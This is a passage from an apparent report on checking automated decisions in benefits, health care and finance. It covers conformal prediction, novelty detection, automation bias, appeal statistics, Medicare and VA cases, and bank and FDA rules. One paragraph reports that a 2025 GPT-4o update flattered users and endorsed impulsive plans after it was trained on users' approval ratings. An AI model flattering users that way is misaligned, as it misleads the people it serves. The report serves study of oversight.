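where $R_g(h)$ is the error rate of model $h$ for group $g$. Suppose this produces a model that wrongly refuses 6 per cent of eligible people with uncommon neurological diseases and 3 per cent of everyone else. The change spares 480 people in the small group. It also wrongly refuses 1,040 more people in the large one, because 3 per cent of 48,000 is much more than 0.83 per cent. An agency might still prefer the second model if refusal does the small group much more harm, but the formula cannot settle that. Nor can it protect a group that is missing from the data, and with only 20 examples of a condition, a flexible model may simply memorise them and appear perfect.

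### Why confidence misleads in unfamiliar cases

If developers cannot collect every rare case in advance, the system needs a way to recognise one when it arrives. Many designers rely on the model's confidence for this. For many models, confidence increases with a case's distance from the decision boundary, which separates the cases the model would approve from those it would refuse.

Suppose the home-care software has learned from people who can walk between 0 and 500 metres that those who walk further are less likely to need help. It calculates the probability of ineligibility from the distance $d$ in metres:

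$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-200)/50}}$$

At 200 metres the probability of being ineligible is 50 per cent, and at 300 metres it is 88 per cent. A man with dementia then applies. He walks two kilometres a day, often gets lost, and forgets to eat. The formula gives a probability of almost 100 per cent that he is ineligible, although the agency has never assessed anyone who could walk that far. The probability is so high because two kilometres is far from the 200-metre boundary, but it is also far from all the data. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn about this in their paper on machine-learning safety.

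*Novelty detection* measures how unusual the input is rather than how confident the model is. The simplest method calculates the distance to the most similar past case, which for this man is at least 1,500 metres away. Another method estimates how common such inputs are and flags the very rare ones.

Both methods work only if the data include the feature that makes the case unusual. In an experiment by Dietterich and Guyer, a neural network learned to recognise six kinds of object in photographs and then received pictures of four others. The network placed most of the new pictures near the centre of its internal map and some among the known kinds, where no measure of distance could pick them out. The National Academies explain that such networks learn only the features their training task requires. If no past home-care decision depended on confusion at night, a claimant whose only problem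 is confusion at night may look ordinary. Training on broader data helps, but neither Dietterich and Guyer nor the National Academies claim that any method detects everything new.

False alarms also limit these detectors. If 100 of the 100,000 claims are novel, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would send about 5,085 claims to caseworkers, of which only 90 would be novel. The agency also cannot know the true detection rate before release. Developers can hold back some unusual cases for testing, but, as the National Academies note, they have to assume that these cases represent the unexpected ones that will arise later.

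### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a single answer with a set of plausible answers. It can be added to almost any model. The home-care agency would set aside $n$ past claims that it did not use for training and for which clinicians have established the right answer. For each one, it calculates a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means the model did badly. It then chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and finds the score $q$ in position

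$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For each new claim, the software keeps every answer whose score would be no higher than $q$.

With 999 claims and an error rate of 5 per cent, $k$ is 950. If the 950th score is 0.8, the software keeps every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.2. A claimant rated 90 per cent likely to be eligible gets the single answer "eligible". One rated 60 per cent likely gets both answers, and the software passes the claim to a person.

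The right answer will be in the set at least 95 per cent of the time, however poor the model is. This is because, if the new claim comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of falling in the first 950. A poor model reaches this rate by producing more two-answer sets.

The guarantee is an average over all claimants. It would hold even if the sets contained the right answer for only 23 per cent of people with uncommon neurological diseases, who make up 4 per cent of claimants, as long as they did so for 98 per cent of everyone else. The agency can calculate a separate $q$ for each group it has identified, but it needs at least 19 past claims from a group to promise 95 per cent. With fewer, it can keep that promise only by including both answers every time. No method can give a useful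 guarantee of this kind for every individual without further assumptions about the data. Even the average guarantee fails if new claims no longer resemble the old ones.

The agency could also misread the 5 per cent as the error rate among claims the software decides. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so all the errors fall on claims with a single answer. If the software passed 60 per cent of claims to caseworkers, up to 12.5 per cent of its decisions could be wrong.

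### Abstention, limits and shut-offs

Conformal sets, novelty detectors and confidence thresholds can all be used to decide when software should abstain, but none is reliable enough to be the only safeguard. Rabanser and colleagues found in tests that a language model's own confidence may help little. Whether abstaining helps also depends on how well people judge the cases they receive, and on what happens to claimants while they wait. People with rare conditions are the most likely to have their cases referred to a person, so they may wait longest.

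The National Academies recommend that an uncertain system gather more information and act cautiously in the meantime. A self-driving car that cannot identify an object ahead should slow down and move closer for a better view. In home care, the software could request a nurse's visit while the claimant's existing care continues. A first-time claimant has no existing care, so the agency would have to offer temporary help or accept that abstaining can do harm.

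Limits and shut-offs cap what a system can do, whatever the reason for its behaviour, so nobody has to recognise the unusual case. A failure on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, shows why they matter. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in its 2013 order against the firm. A technician had copied new trading code to only seven of eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and on the eighth server the switch still turned on that function. The old function kept sending orders because it no longer registered that customers' orders had been filled.

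In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which turned on the old function there too. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit.

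A rule already in force required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset credit or capital limits or appeared to be mistakes. The SEC found that Knight had broken it and fined the firm $12 million. American exchanges also have circuit breakers, which pause all trading if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 or 13 per cent in a day and end it for the day at 20 per cent. Price bands for individual shares followed in 2013. Both controls respond to prices, so a firm can build up a ruinous position while prices stay within their limits. An enforced limit on the firm's own holdings would have stopped Knight much sooner, even though nobody had foreseen the faulty server.

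The home-care agency refuses about 51,000 claims a year, or roughly 200 each working day. It could stop sending refusal letters automatically whenever refusals passed 300 in a day, which would catch a badly faulty update on its first day. The same limit would miss a fault that caused two people with motor neurone disease to be wrongly refused each week. A shut-off also needs a safe state to return to. A trading firm can usually stop trading, but if a benefits agency stops deciding claims, people go without care.

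### Language models and unusual cases

Language models are trained on far more text about rare diseases than any single doctor has read, which might make them better in unusual cases. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested this in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to request information and tests before making a diagnosis. With OpenAI's o3 model, it was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for 21 physicians.

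The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage because they could not consult colleagues or reference works. Doctors had already solved and written up the cases, and the set included no healthy people, so it could not show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. The result is good evidence about rare conditions that are well described, but it provides little evidence about those absent from the medical literature.

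In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) made 68 medical exam questions less familiar by replacing the right option with "None of the other answers". The accuracy of six models fell by between about 9 and nearly 40 percentage points, which suggests that some had relied on recognising a familiar pattern. The models that reasoned at length before answering lost the least accuracy, and newer ones may do better still. People may also find the altered questions harder.

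Evidence from finance is more limited. Khatchadourian's 2026 study of suspicious transactions, for instance, used 50 made-up alerts. Even if a model had handled all 50 correctly, its error rate on similar alerts could still be as high as about 6 per cent, by the rule of three, and it could be much higher on a type of fraud that the test did not include.

### Restricting the conditions or adapting to them

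George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, says that safety engineers tend to respond to these limits by restricting where a system may operate, whereas machine-learning researchers tend to try to build models that work everywhere (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

The argument for restricting a system to certain conditions is that evidence about its safety applies only to the conditions in which it was collected. A lorry's driving software might operate only on motorways, in daylight and in good weather. Similarly, the home-care agency could let its software decide only those types of claim for which clinicians had audited 3,000 past decisions and found no errors, and give the rest to caseworkers. But the detector that determines whether a case is within bounds may be wrong, for example when a form fails to record that the claimant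 has dementia. The agency also cannot restrict its claimants, who will apply whatever medical condition they have.

Dietterich argues that restricting a system to permitted conditions is not enough, because new things turn up even within those conditions, such as new diseases or new vehicles on motorways. He wants an "outer loop" in which the organisation detects novelties, collects data on them, retrains the system and tests it again. In his lecture he adds that designs tuned closely to known hazards tend to be fragile when an unknown one occurs, so an organisation should keep its design tools and staff ready to make changes.

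Adaptation, however, can invalidate the evidence that restriction preserves. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the software for a long time without failure seems to be the only way to be confident that it hasn't. If the home-care agency retrained its model every month, it would have to restart the 30-year count for motor neurone disease each time, unless it could show that the change had not affected decisions in those cases.

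The National Academies recommend both approaches, and they fit together fairly well for a benefits agency. The software would decide only the types of claim it had been proven on, caseworkers would decide the rest, and the agency would extend the software's role as the caseworkers' decisions accumulated. This is slower than many managers would like, and it saves less money because the claims left to staff take the longest.

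Dietterich suggests counting anomalies and near misses as well as accidents, because they can reveal a new kind of failure before anyone is hurt. Some are easy to overlook. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way of a self-driving car, the car's records may show that it kept a safe distance. A similar near miss in home care is a claim that the software would have refused if a caseworker hadn't noticed the mistake and telephoned a colleague. If the agency records only the final approval, it loses one of the few warnings it will get about a rare condition.

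## Whether feedback and human review correct errors

There are four channels for correcting errors in automated decisions: a user can override the software, an affected person can appeal, an agency can monitor what happens to people after it has decided, and anyone who sees harm can report an incident. All four depend on someone noticing the error.

### When users override the software

The home-care caseworker has to suspect an error before she can override the software. To act on that suspicion, she needs the same records, time and authority as an appeal reviewer. Someone also has to tell her afterwards whether she was right, because otherwise she cannot learn when to distrust the software.

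The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which compensates people for injuries and illnesses connected with military service, has neglected that last step. Its rating software applies rules to each claim, and staff can override the result. The department's inspector general found nearly 10,000 unwarranted or poorly justified overrides between April and September 2024, according to FedScoop's *VA OIG*. In many cases, staff called veterans back for another medical examination, which some veterans find frightening. Staff received no regular feedback on their overrides, and some did not know that the software had tools for reviewing them.

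Only a dozen of the overrides led to improper payments, totaling a little over $67,000. But the audit shows that an override is evidence of a disagreement, and sometimes the software is right. An agency that counted every override as a software error would therefore misclassify some of them.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias leads users to make the opposite mistake of trusting the software and leaving a wrong result in place. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the software did not flag.

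*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with the help of suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
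|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. The product did not exist, however, and few hospitals would keep software that was wrong 30 per cent of the time. The experiment shows how far misplaced trust can mislead an expert, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens at work.

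Experts doing their usual work seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on online crowd workers, who had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed tissue samples with AI support and dropped a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure made these errors larger but no more frequent.

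Human review can be a weak check even when a percentage of this kind is low, because the percentage includes all the cases in which the advice was right and there was nothing to catch. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered a total of 736 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Wrong advice persuaded the physicians to abandon a correct answer 17 times, which is 2.3 per cent of all the decisions. But the physician was right and the model was wrong in only 48 cases, so the check failed in 35 per cent of the cases where it was needed.

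The physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited sources supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. These numbers are small. The researchers also did not assign the supportive sources at random, so some of the gap may come from harder questions rather than from the sources.

People also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those who could use a language model scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those who could not scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments, because their notes were almost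 indistinguishable from those of doctors without the chatbot. This does not show whether the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment.

### Making overrides work

The evidence for explanations as a safeguard is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the software's answer is much easier than working out one's own. An explanation such as "Refused because an adult relative lives at this address" is useful because the caseworker can check it by asking the claimant one question.

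Asking people to decide before they see the software's advice also reduces over-reliance. But it still leaves many errors, as in Chanda's study, where all the physicians had recorded an answer first.

In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. The VA's inspector general wants clearer justifications for overrides, but requiring them could discourage overrides. A caseworker who has to write three paragraphs to overrule the software but can agree with one click will probably agree more often. An agency could avoid this imbalance by asking for the same short justification either way.

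In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government software. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies can make faulty software look legitimate. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to show evidence that its form of oversight works and to submit that evidence to public review.

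Green's conclusion about human ability is too broad, given that Chanda's physicians later resisted wrong advice about two times in three. But his remedy is well supported, because results vary so much with the task and the people. The home-care agency could add a few dozen deliberately wrong recommendations to its caseworkers' files, without sending the resulting letters, and count how many the caseworkers catch. If the software wrongly refused 1,000 people and the caseworkers caught two-thirds of the mistakes, about 330 people would still lose their care. If they caught only a fifth, as the inexperienced radiologists did, 800 people would lose it.

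### The arithmetic of appeals

An appeal takes longer than an override and leaves the work to the person harmed, so many errors never reach a reviewer. Suppose that 10 per cent of the agency's 1,000 wrongly refused claimants appeal and that 80 per cent of those win:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.80 = 80$$

The agency corrects 80 mistakes and leaves 920. In 900 of the uncorrected cases, the person never appealed, and in the other 20, an eligible person appealed and lost. Perfect reviewers would raise the number of corrections only to 100, while doubling the appeal rate would raise it to 160.

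Managers might read an 80 per cent success rate as a sign that most refusals are wrong, and critics often do. But the same appeal record can come from agencies with very different error rates. In this example, nobody whom the agency refused correctly appeals:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 51,000 | 51,000 |
| Wrongful refusals | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 100 | 100 |
| Successful appeals | 80 | 80 |
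| Wrongful refusals left uncorrected | 920 | 9,920 |

Agency B makes ten times as many mistakes as Agency A, but its claimants are one-tenth as likely to appeal, perhaps because its letters are harder to understand. People who appeal are self-selected, so their results are weak evidence about everyone else.

### Prior authorisation in Medicare

Medicare is the American public insurance scheme for people who are over 65 or disabled. More than half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The insurers require advance approval, called prior authorisation, for many treatments, and some use AI to review the requests. In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests, according to official data in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors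 appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those appealed.

Appeals therefore changed about 9 per cent of all denials. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the appeal data are consistent with any share of wrong denials from 9 per cent, if every unappealed denial was justified, to 98 per cent, if none was.

A random sample of denials can be used to estimate how often insurers wrongly refuse care. According to Pandya's legal summary, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) drew 250 denials at random from those issued by 15 of the largest insurers in one week of June 2019. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* found that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, patients appealed only 7.5 per cent of denials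 and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals, a success rate about six times the error rate found by the audit. If the week was typical, appeals corrected at most about half of the wrongful denials.

The two measures differ partly because an appeal can succeed on new evidence. KFF notes that a reversal may mean the original request lacked a document. Success also depends on who reviews the appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47 per cent in Medicaid plans and 43 per cent in plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. In Medicare Advantage, an independent body automatically reviews any denial that the insurer upholds, which may make insurers look harder for their own mistakes. A high reversal rate can therefore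 reflect a better appeal process. Insurers need only publish percentages, so one that reports no successful appeals may have received no appeals.

Extreme rates still deserve investigation. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that insurers reversed 95 per cent of appealed denials from June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. When nearly every appeal succeeds, something is probably wrong with the first review. Patients and doctors had appealed only 18 per cent of the denials, and the inspector general was worried about the 82 per cent that nobody had challenged. Many patients do not know that they can appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026).

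Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, long required prior authorisation for only a few services. In January 2026 it began WISeR, a six-state pilot in which private technology companies use tools such as AI to review requests for more than a dozen procedures. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes two safeguards: a clinician must review every denial, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

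Feedback and human review can both miss errors. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that clinicians with heavy workloads will often defer to the AI. If patients appealed and won at the rates in the home-care example, a company would keep its payment for 92 per cent of its wrongful denials. The real share could be higher, since appeals reversed fewer than 2 per cent of all denials in traditional Medicare's older prior-authorisation programmes in 2022, according to KFF's analysis of the 2024 data. Companies can also lose pay for poor quality scores, which don't depend on appeals.

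Some WISeR patients could not have appealed at first because they had no decision to appeal. In February 2026 the agency that runs Medicare told the Arizona contractor that the company had sent no decision letters. The New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a letter, some for 23 days, although its agreement allowed three. Both companies blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed most or all of the problems. Hanson adds that this correspondence does not establish whether any patient lost necessary care.

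### Outcomes that nobody observes

An agency can monitor outcomes by recording what happened after each decision, comparing this with what the software predicted, and correcting the software. This should catch errors that overrides and appeals miss, because it doesn't depend on anyone objecting, but the decision itself often prevents the agency from seeing the outcome.

A lender learns whether the people it approved repay their loans, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, because the label that marks a prediction as right or wrong exists only for some cases. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of those approved default. This 5 per cent default rate doesn't show whether the refusals were justified. The lender's records would be the same whether 200 of the 400 people it refused would have defaulted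 or only 20, which is the same rate as among the people it approved. Retraining the software on these records wouldn't help, because they don't show which refused applicants would have repaid.

WISeR has the same gap. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, epidural steroid injections, a treatment for back pain, fell by 15.0 per cent in the pilot states relative to other states. Other targeted services fell by 19.5 per cent. The researchers could measure these declines but could not tell whether the treatments patients did not get would have been wasteful or necessary.

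Even an outcome the agency sees may be misleading, because the decision can change it. If a hospital's software warns of sepsis and the doctors give antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the correct warning will look like a false alarm. Similarly, if a woman receiving home care doesn't fall in the bath because a carer helps her, software trained on her record could predict that people like her don't fall, and refuse them home care.

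Decisions also determine where an agency looks for errors. Suppose 5 per cent of benefit claims in each of two towns contain an error. The agency reviews 800 claims in the first town and 200 in the second, and finds 40 errors in the first and 10 in the second. If it allocates each year's 1,000 reviews in proportion to the errors found the year before, the first town will get 800 every year, even though the error rates are equal. The agency can avoid this by comparing errors per review instead of total errors.

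### Sampling the missing cases

A *random audit* can cover people who never complained. If independent clinicians reassessed 500 of the home-care agency's 51,000 refusals, chosen at random, they could expect to find about 10 mistakes. From that result, the agency could estimate that it wrongly refuses roughly 500 to 1,900 people a year. The range is wide, but the appeals office would have known of only 80 of these people.

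Agencies often dispute such estimates, sometimes with bad arithmetic. The VA's inspector general sampled decisions about painful scars and estimated that 38 per cent of 47,300 contained at least one error, according to Military Times' *Errors in disability cases for ‘painful scars’ resulted in overpayment* (2026). The department objected that the auditors had looked at only 0.27 per cent of the decisions. But the precision of a random sample depends on its size, and hardly at all on its share of the total. The department's stronger objection was that most of the errors were procedural and that only seven of the 130 decisions examined had led to improper payments. It then put these at 0.015 per cent of all the decisions by dividing seven by 47,300, as though the auditors had checked every decision.

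An audit works when an expert can establish the right answer from the file or a visit, but no expert can tell whether a refused borrower would have repaid. A lender therefore needs *limited trial approvals*, in which it lends to a small random group of people it would normally refuse. Suppose it makes 200 of these loans and 170 borrowers (85 per cent) repay. The lender in the earlier example needed at least 83 per cent to break even, so its cut-off may be too strict, but the margin of error is about 5 percentage points and it would need more loans to be sure. Defaulting can do the other 30 borrowers lasting damage, which the lender can limit by keeping the loans small and choosing only from people just below its cut-off. For a benefits agency, trial approvals mainly cost money, though they can also harm recipients if it withdraws their care when the trial ends.

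*Outcome sampling* follows people after the decision. The agency could contact 500 refused claimants after three months and ask whether they had fallen, missed their medicine or gone into hospital. This can reveal harm to people whom the agency refused correctly under its own rules, which an eligibility audit would miss. The people in most trouble may be the hardest to reach, so the agency would have to check hospital and death records for those who don't answer.

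### Veterans' claims and the missing denominator

Incident reports can reveal a fault that no routine check was designed to find, but somebody has to recognise the harm, connect it with the software and report it to an organisation that investigates. This happened fairly quickly in WISeR, where complaints from doctors and hospitals led Medicare's administrators to question the Washington contractor's pattern of denials within three months. But the public could not read their letter until October, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained it through a lawsuit. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of more than 800 pages of records.

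The number of incidents is hard to interpret because it depends on three quantities:

$$\text{reports} = \text{decisions} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{share of errors reported}$$

A rise in reports may mean that the system has become worse, that people use it more, or that they have become better at reporting. The VA is now in a dispute of this kind. In December 2021 it introduced Automated Decision Support, a tool that gathers a veteran's medical records, searches them for keywords and writes a summary. It also decides whether the claim is ready or needs another medical examination. A human rater then uses the summary to decide how much compensation the veteran should receive.

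The department counted more than 66,000 errors in collecting evidence in fiscal year 2021 and over 329,000 in fiscal 2026, according to an investigation by The Beam, an Arizona State University newsroom, published by KSL. The department counts these errors only when a veteran appeals, so the true number could be much higher. Its press secretary said there was no evidence that the tool causes errors and attributed the rise to appeals, because the number of denials sent to higher-level review quadrupled between 2020 and 2026.

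That explanation could account for most of the increase. Four times as many reviews would raise the error count from 66,000 to 264,000 even if the claims were no worse. It doesn't explain why the share of reviewed decisions that senior reviewers sent back rose from 23 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 35 per cent in fiscal 2026. When The Beam asked the press secretary about these figures, he did not address them.

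The rising share is still weak evidence against the tool, because the published figures don't separate automated mistakes from human ones, and veterans may now be appealing different kinds of claims. A VA official told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was close to 94 per cent, the highest in two years. That figure comes from a sample that included approvals, so it can be correct even if errors are becoming more common in the denials that veterans appeal.

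Individual cases show how the tool could cause errors. In 2025 the Board of Veterans' Appeals found significant discrepancies between an automated summary and a veteran's service records. The department had refused the veteran's asthma claim without arranging an examination. Staff at three regional offices also told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often misses evidence. Overlooking such evidence is an error of omission, because a rater who relies on the summary has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

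The department extended the tool to new offices and medical conditions over several years, so it could settle much of the dispute by comparing claims from before and after each extension. Reviewers could count the missing records and examinations in a random sample of those claims, whether or not the veteran appealed. The department plans to use the tool on 90 per cent of claims by the end of 2027, which will leave few claims for comparison.

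Complaints are even less useful for finding wrongful approvals. Another VA system, which decides claims from the families of veterans who have died, wrongly approved at least $2.7 million in payments between September 2023 and August 2024, according to Nieberg's *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (2026). In one case it confused hypertension with pulmonary hypertension, a different disease, and paid the family $22,692. A family may not discover such a mistake until the department tries to take the money back. An audit found these mistakes. WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (2026) reports that the audit also found errors in about 8,000 of 8,100 automated decisions, but most were defects in the letters, such as a missing summary of the evidence. The auditors found no wrongful denials.

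### When users approve of the wrong answer

Developers can also ask users to rate a system's answers and train it on the ratings, but people may give high ratings to answers that are bad for them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it too agreeable. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

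OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training, and it believed this had weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

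Professional users can make similar mistakes. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians tended to feel more confident when they had a decision aid, but their confidence was not related to its accuracy. They were right 62.5 per cent of the time when the aid was right and 40.0 per cent when it was wrong.

If the VA trained its tool on raters' approval, the training could reward incomplete summaries. A summary that leaves out a complicated record is shorter and easier to use, and the rater cannot mark it down for omitting evidence she has never seen. Someone would have to compare a random sample of summaries with the full files to find out which are complete.

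## What the rules require in health, finance and public administration

Checking a random sample of summaries against the full files takes staff time, and an organisation that automated its decisions to save money may not do so unless a regulator can require it. Official rules differ in which software they cover, which of the four properties they address, and what happens to organisations that ignore them.

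### Banks' models after SR 26-2

American banks use statistical models to decide who gets credit, detect fraud and estimate how much capital they need. For 15 years, supervisors' expectations for these models came mainly from a document called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

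Under the new guidance, a bank should validate a model, normally before its first use. Validators assess the model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and data. They also compare its outputs with what later happened, which is called outcomes analysis, and monitor whether it still works as customers, products and markets change. If its performance falls outside the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, but should then restrict its use or watch it more closely.

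The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. Under the guidance, banks should also listen to feedback from the model's users, but these are the bank's own staff, such as a manager who questions a surprising result, and rejected applicants have no part in the process.

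Outcomes analysis protects the bank better than it protects applicants. If a lender's model predicts that 5 per cent of borrowers will default and 9 per cent do, the analysis will reveal the error. But it won't reveal wrongful refusals, because the bank can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid (the selective labels problem). The regulators define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and let banks give less attention to models with little effect on the business. A bank could therefore do little more than monitor a model for a minor loan product, even if its mistakes ruined some applicants. Other laws protect applicants more directly, for example by requiring lenders to give them reasons for a refusal.

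SR 26-2 has four important limits:

- It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and AI agents.
- It excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Income averaging of the kind used in Robodebt would probably not count as a model.
- The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.
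- It sets no enforceable standards, and non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe or unsound practices.

Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators dropped the old guidance's discussions of early-warning metrics, checks of computer code and override analysis. A lender that stops studying overrides loses a chance to learn whether its loan officers were right to overrule the model. The regulators also put less emphasis on separating validators from developers within the organisation, and more on how rigorous the review is.

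The exclusion of newer AI may be temporary. The OCC, which regulates national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask banks formally about their use of AI. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that supervisors have been questioning banks about AI but are not yet telling them what to do.

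### Which medical software the FDA reviews

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices according to their risk, whether or not they contain AI. Before selling the riskiest devices, manufacturers must provide reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Most AI-enabled devices reach the market through an easier route, by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Manufacturers must later report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, usually within 30 days.

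A significant change to a device normally requires a new FDA review, which is awkward for models that developers retrain often. Since 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and their expected effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. For example, the maker of a sepsis alert might plan to retrain it on each hospital's records and release the new version only if it detects at least 60 per cent of cases in a fixed test. The manufacturer would propose that threshold itself, but would need a new review to depart from it once the plan was authorised.

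The FDA never reviews much of the software used in health care. In 2016 Congress removed certain functions from the definition of a device, including some *clinical decision support*, which gives health professionals information or recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion, which requires software to meet four conditions. One, quoted in Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software does not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns. It must also work with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines, and support a professional's decision rather than drive it. Tools for patients and caregivers generally remain devices, according to the CITI Program, a training provider.

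The fourth condition is that the maker intends professionals to be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. This wording, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), concerns the software's intended purpose rather than what professionals do with it. The difference matters because people can review the basis for bad advice and still follow it, as some of the physicians in Chanda's study did. By contrast, the European court judged SCHUFA's credit scores by their actual effect on banks' decisions.

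The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026, issuing guidance that allows companies to sell more products without prior review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that the agency made these changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual. Covington reports that critics of the 2022 version had accused the agency of adding conditions that were arguably not in the statute. The guidance is non-binding, as Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* notes, but the exclusion in the statute is law.

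The 2016 law also excludes administrative software for health care facilities, including programs that determine eligibility for benefits or use past claims to predict future use of care. The hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs may well be excluded too. The FDA's rules concentrate on diagnosis and treatment, so they can leave out software that determines who receives care.

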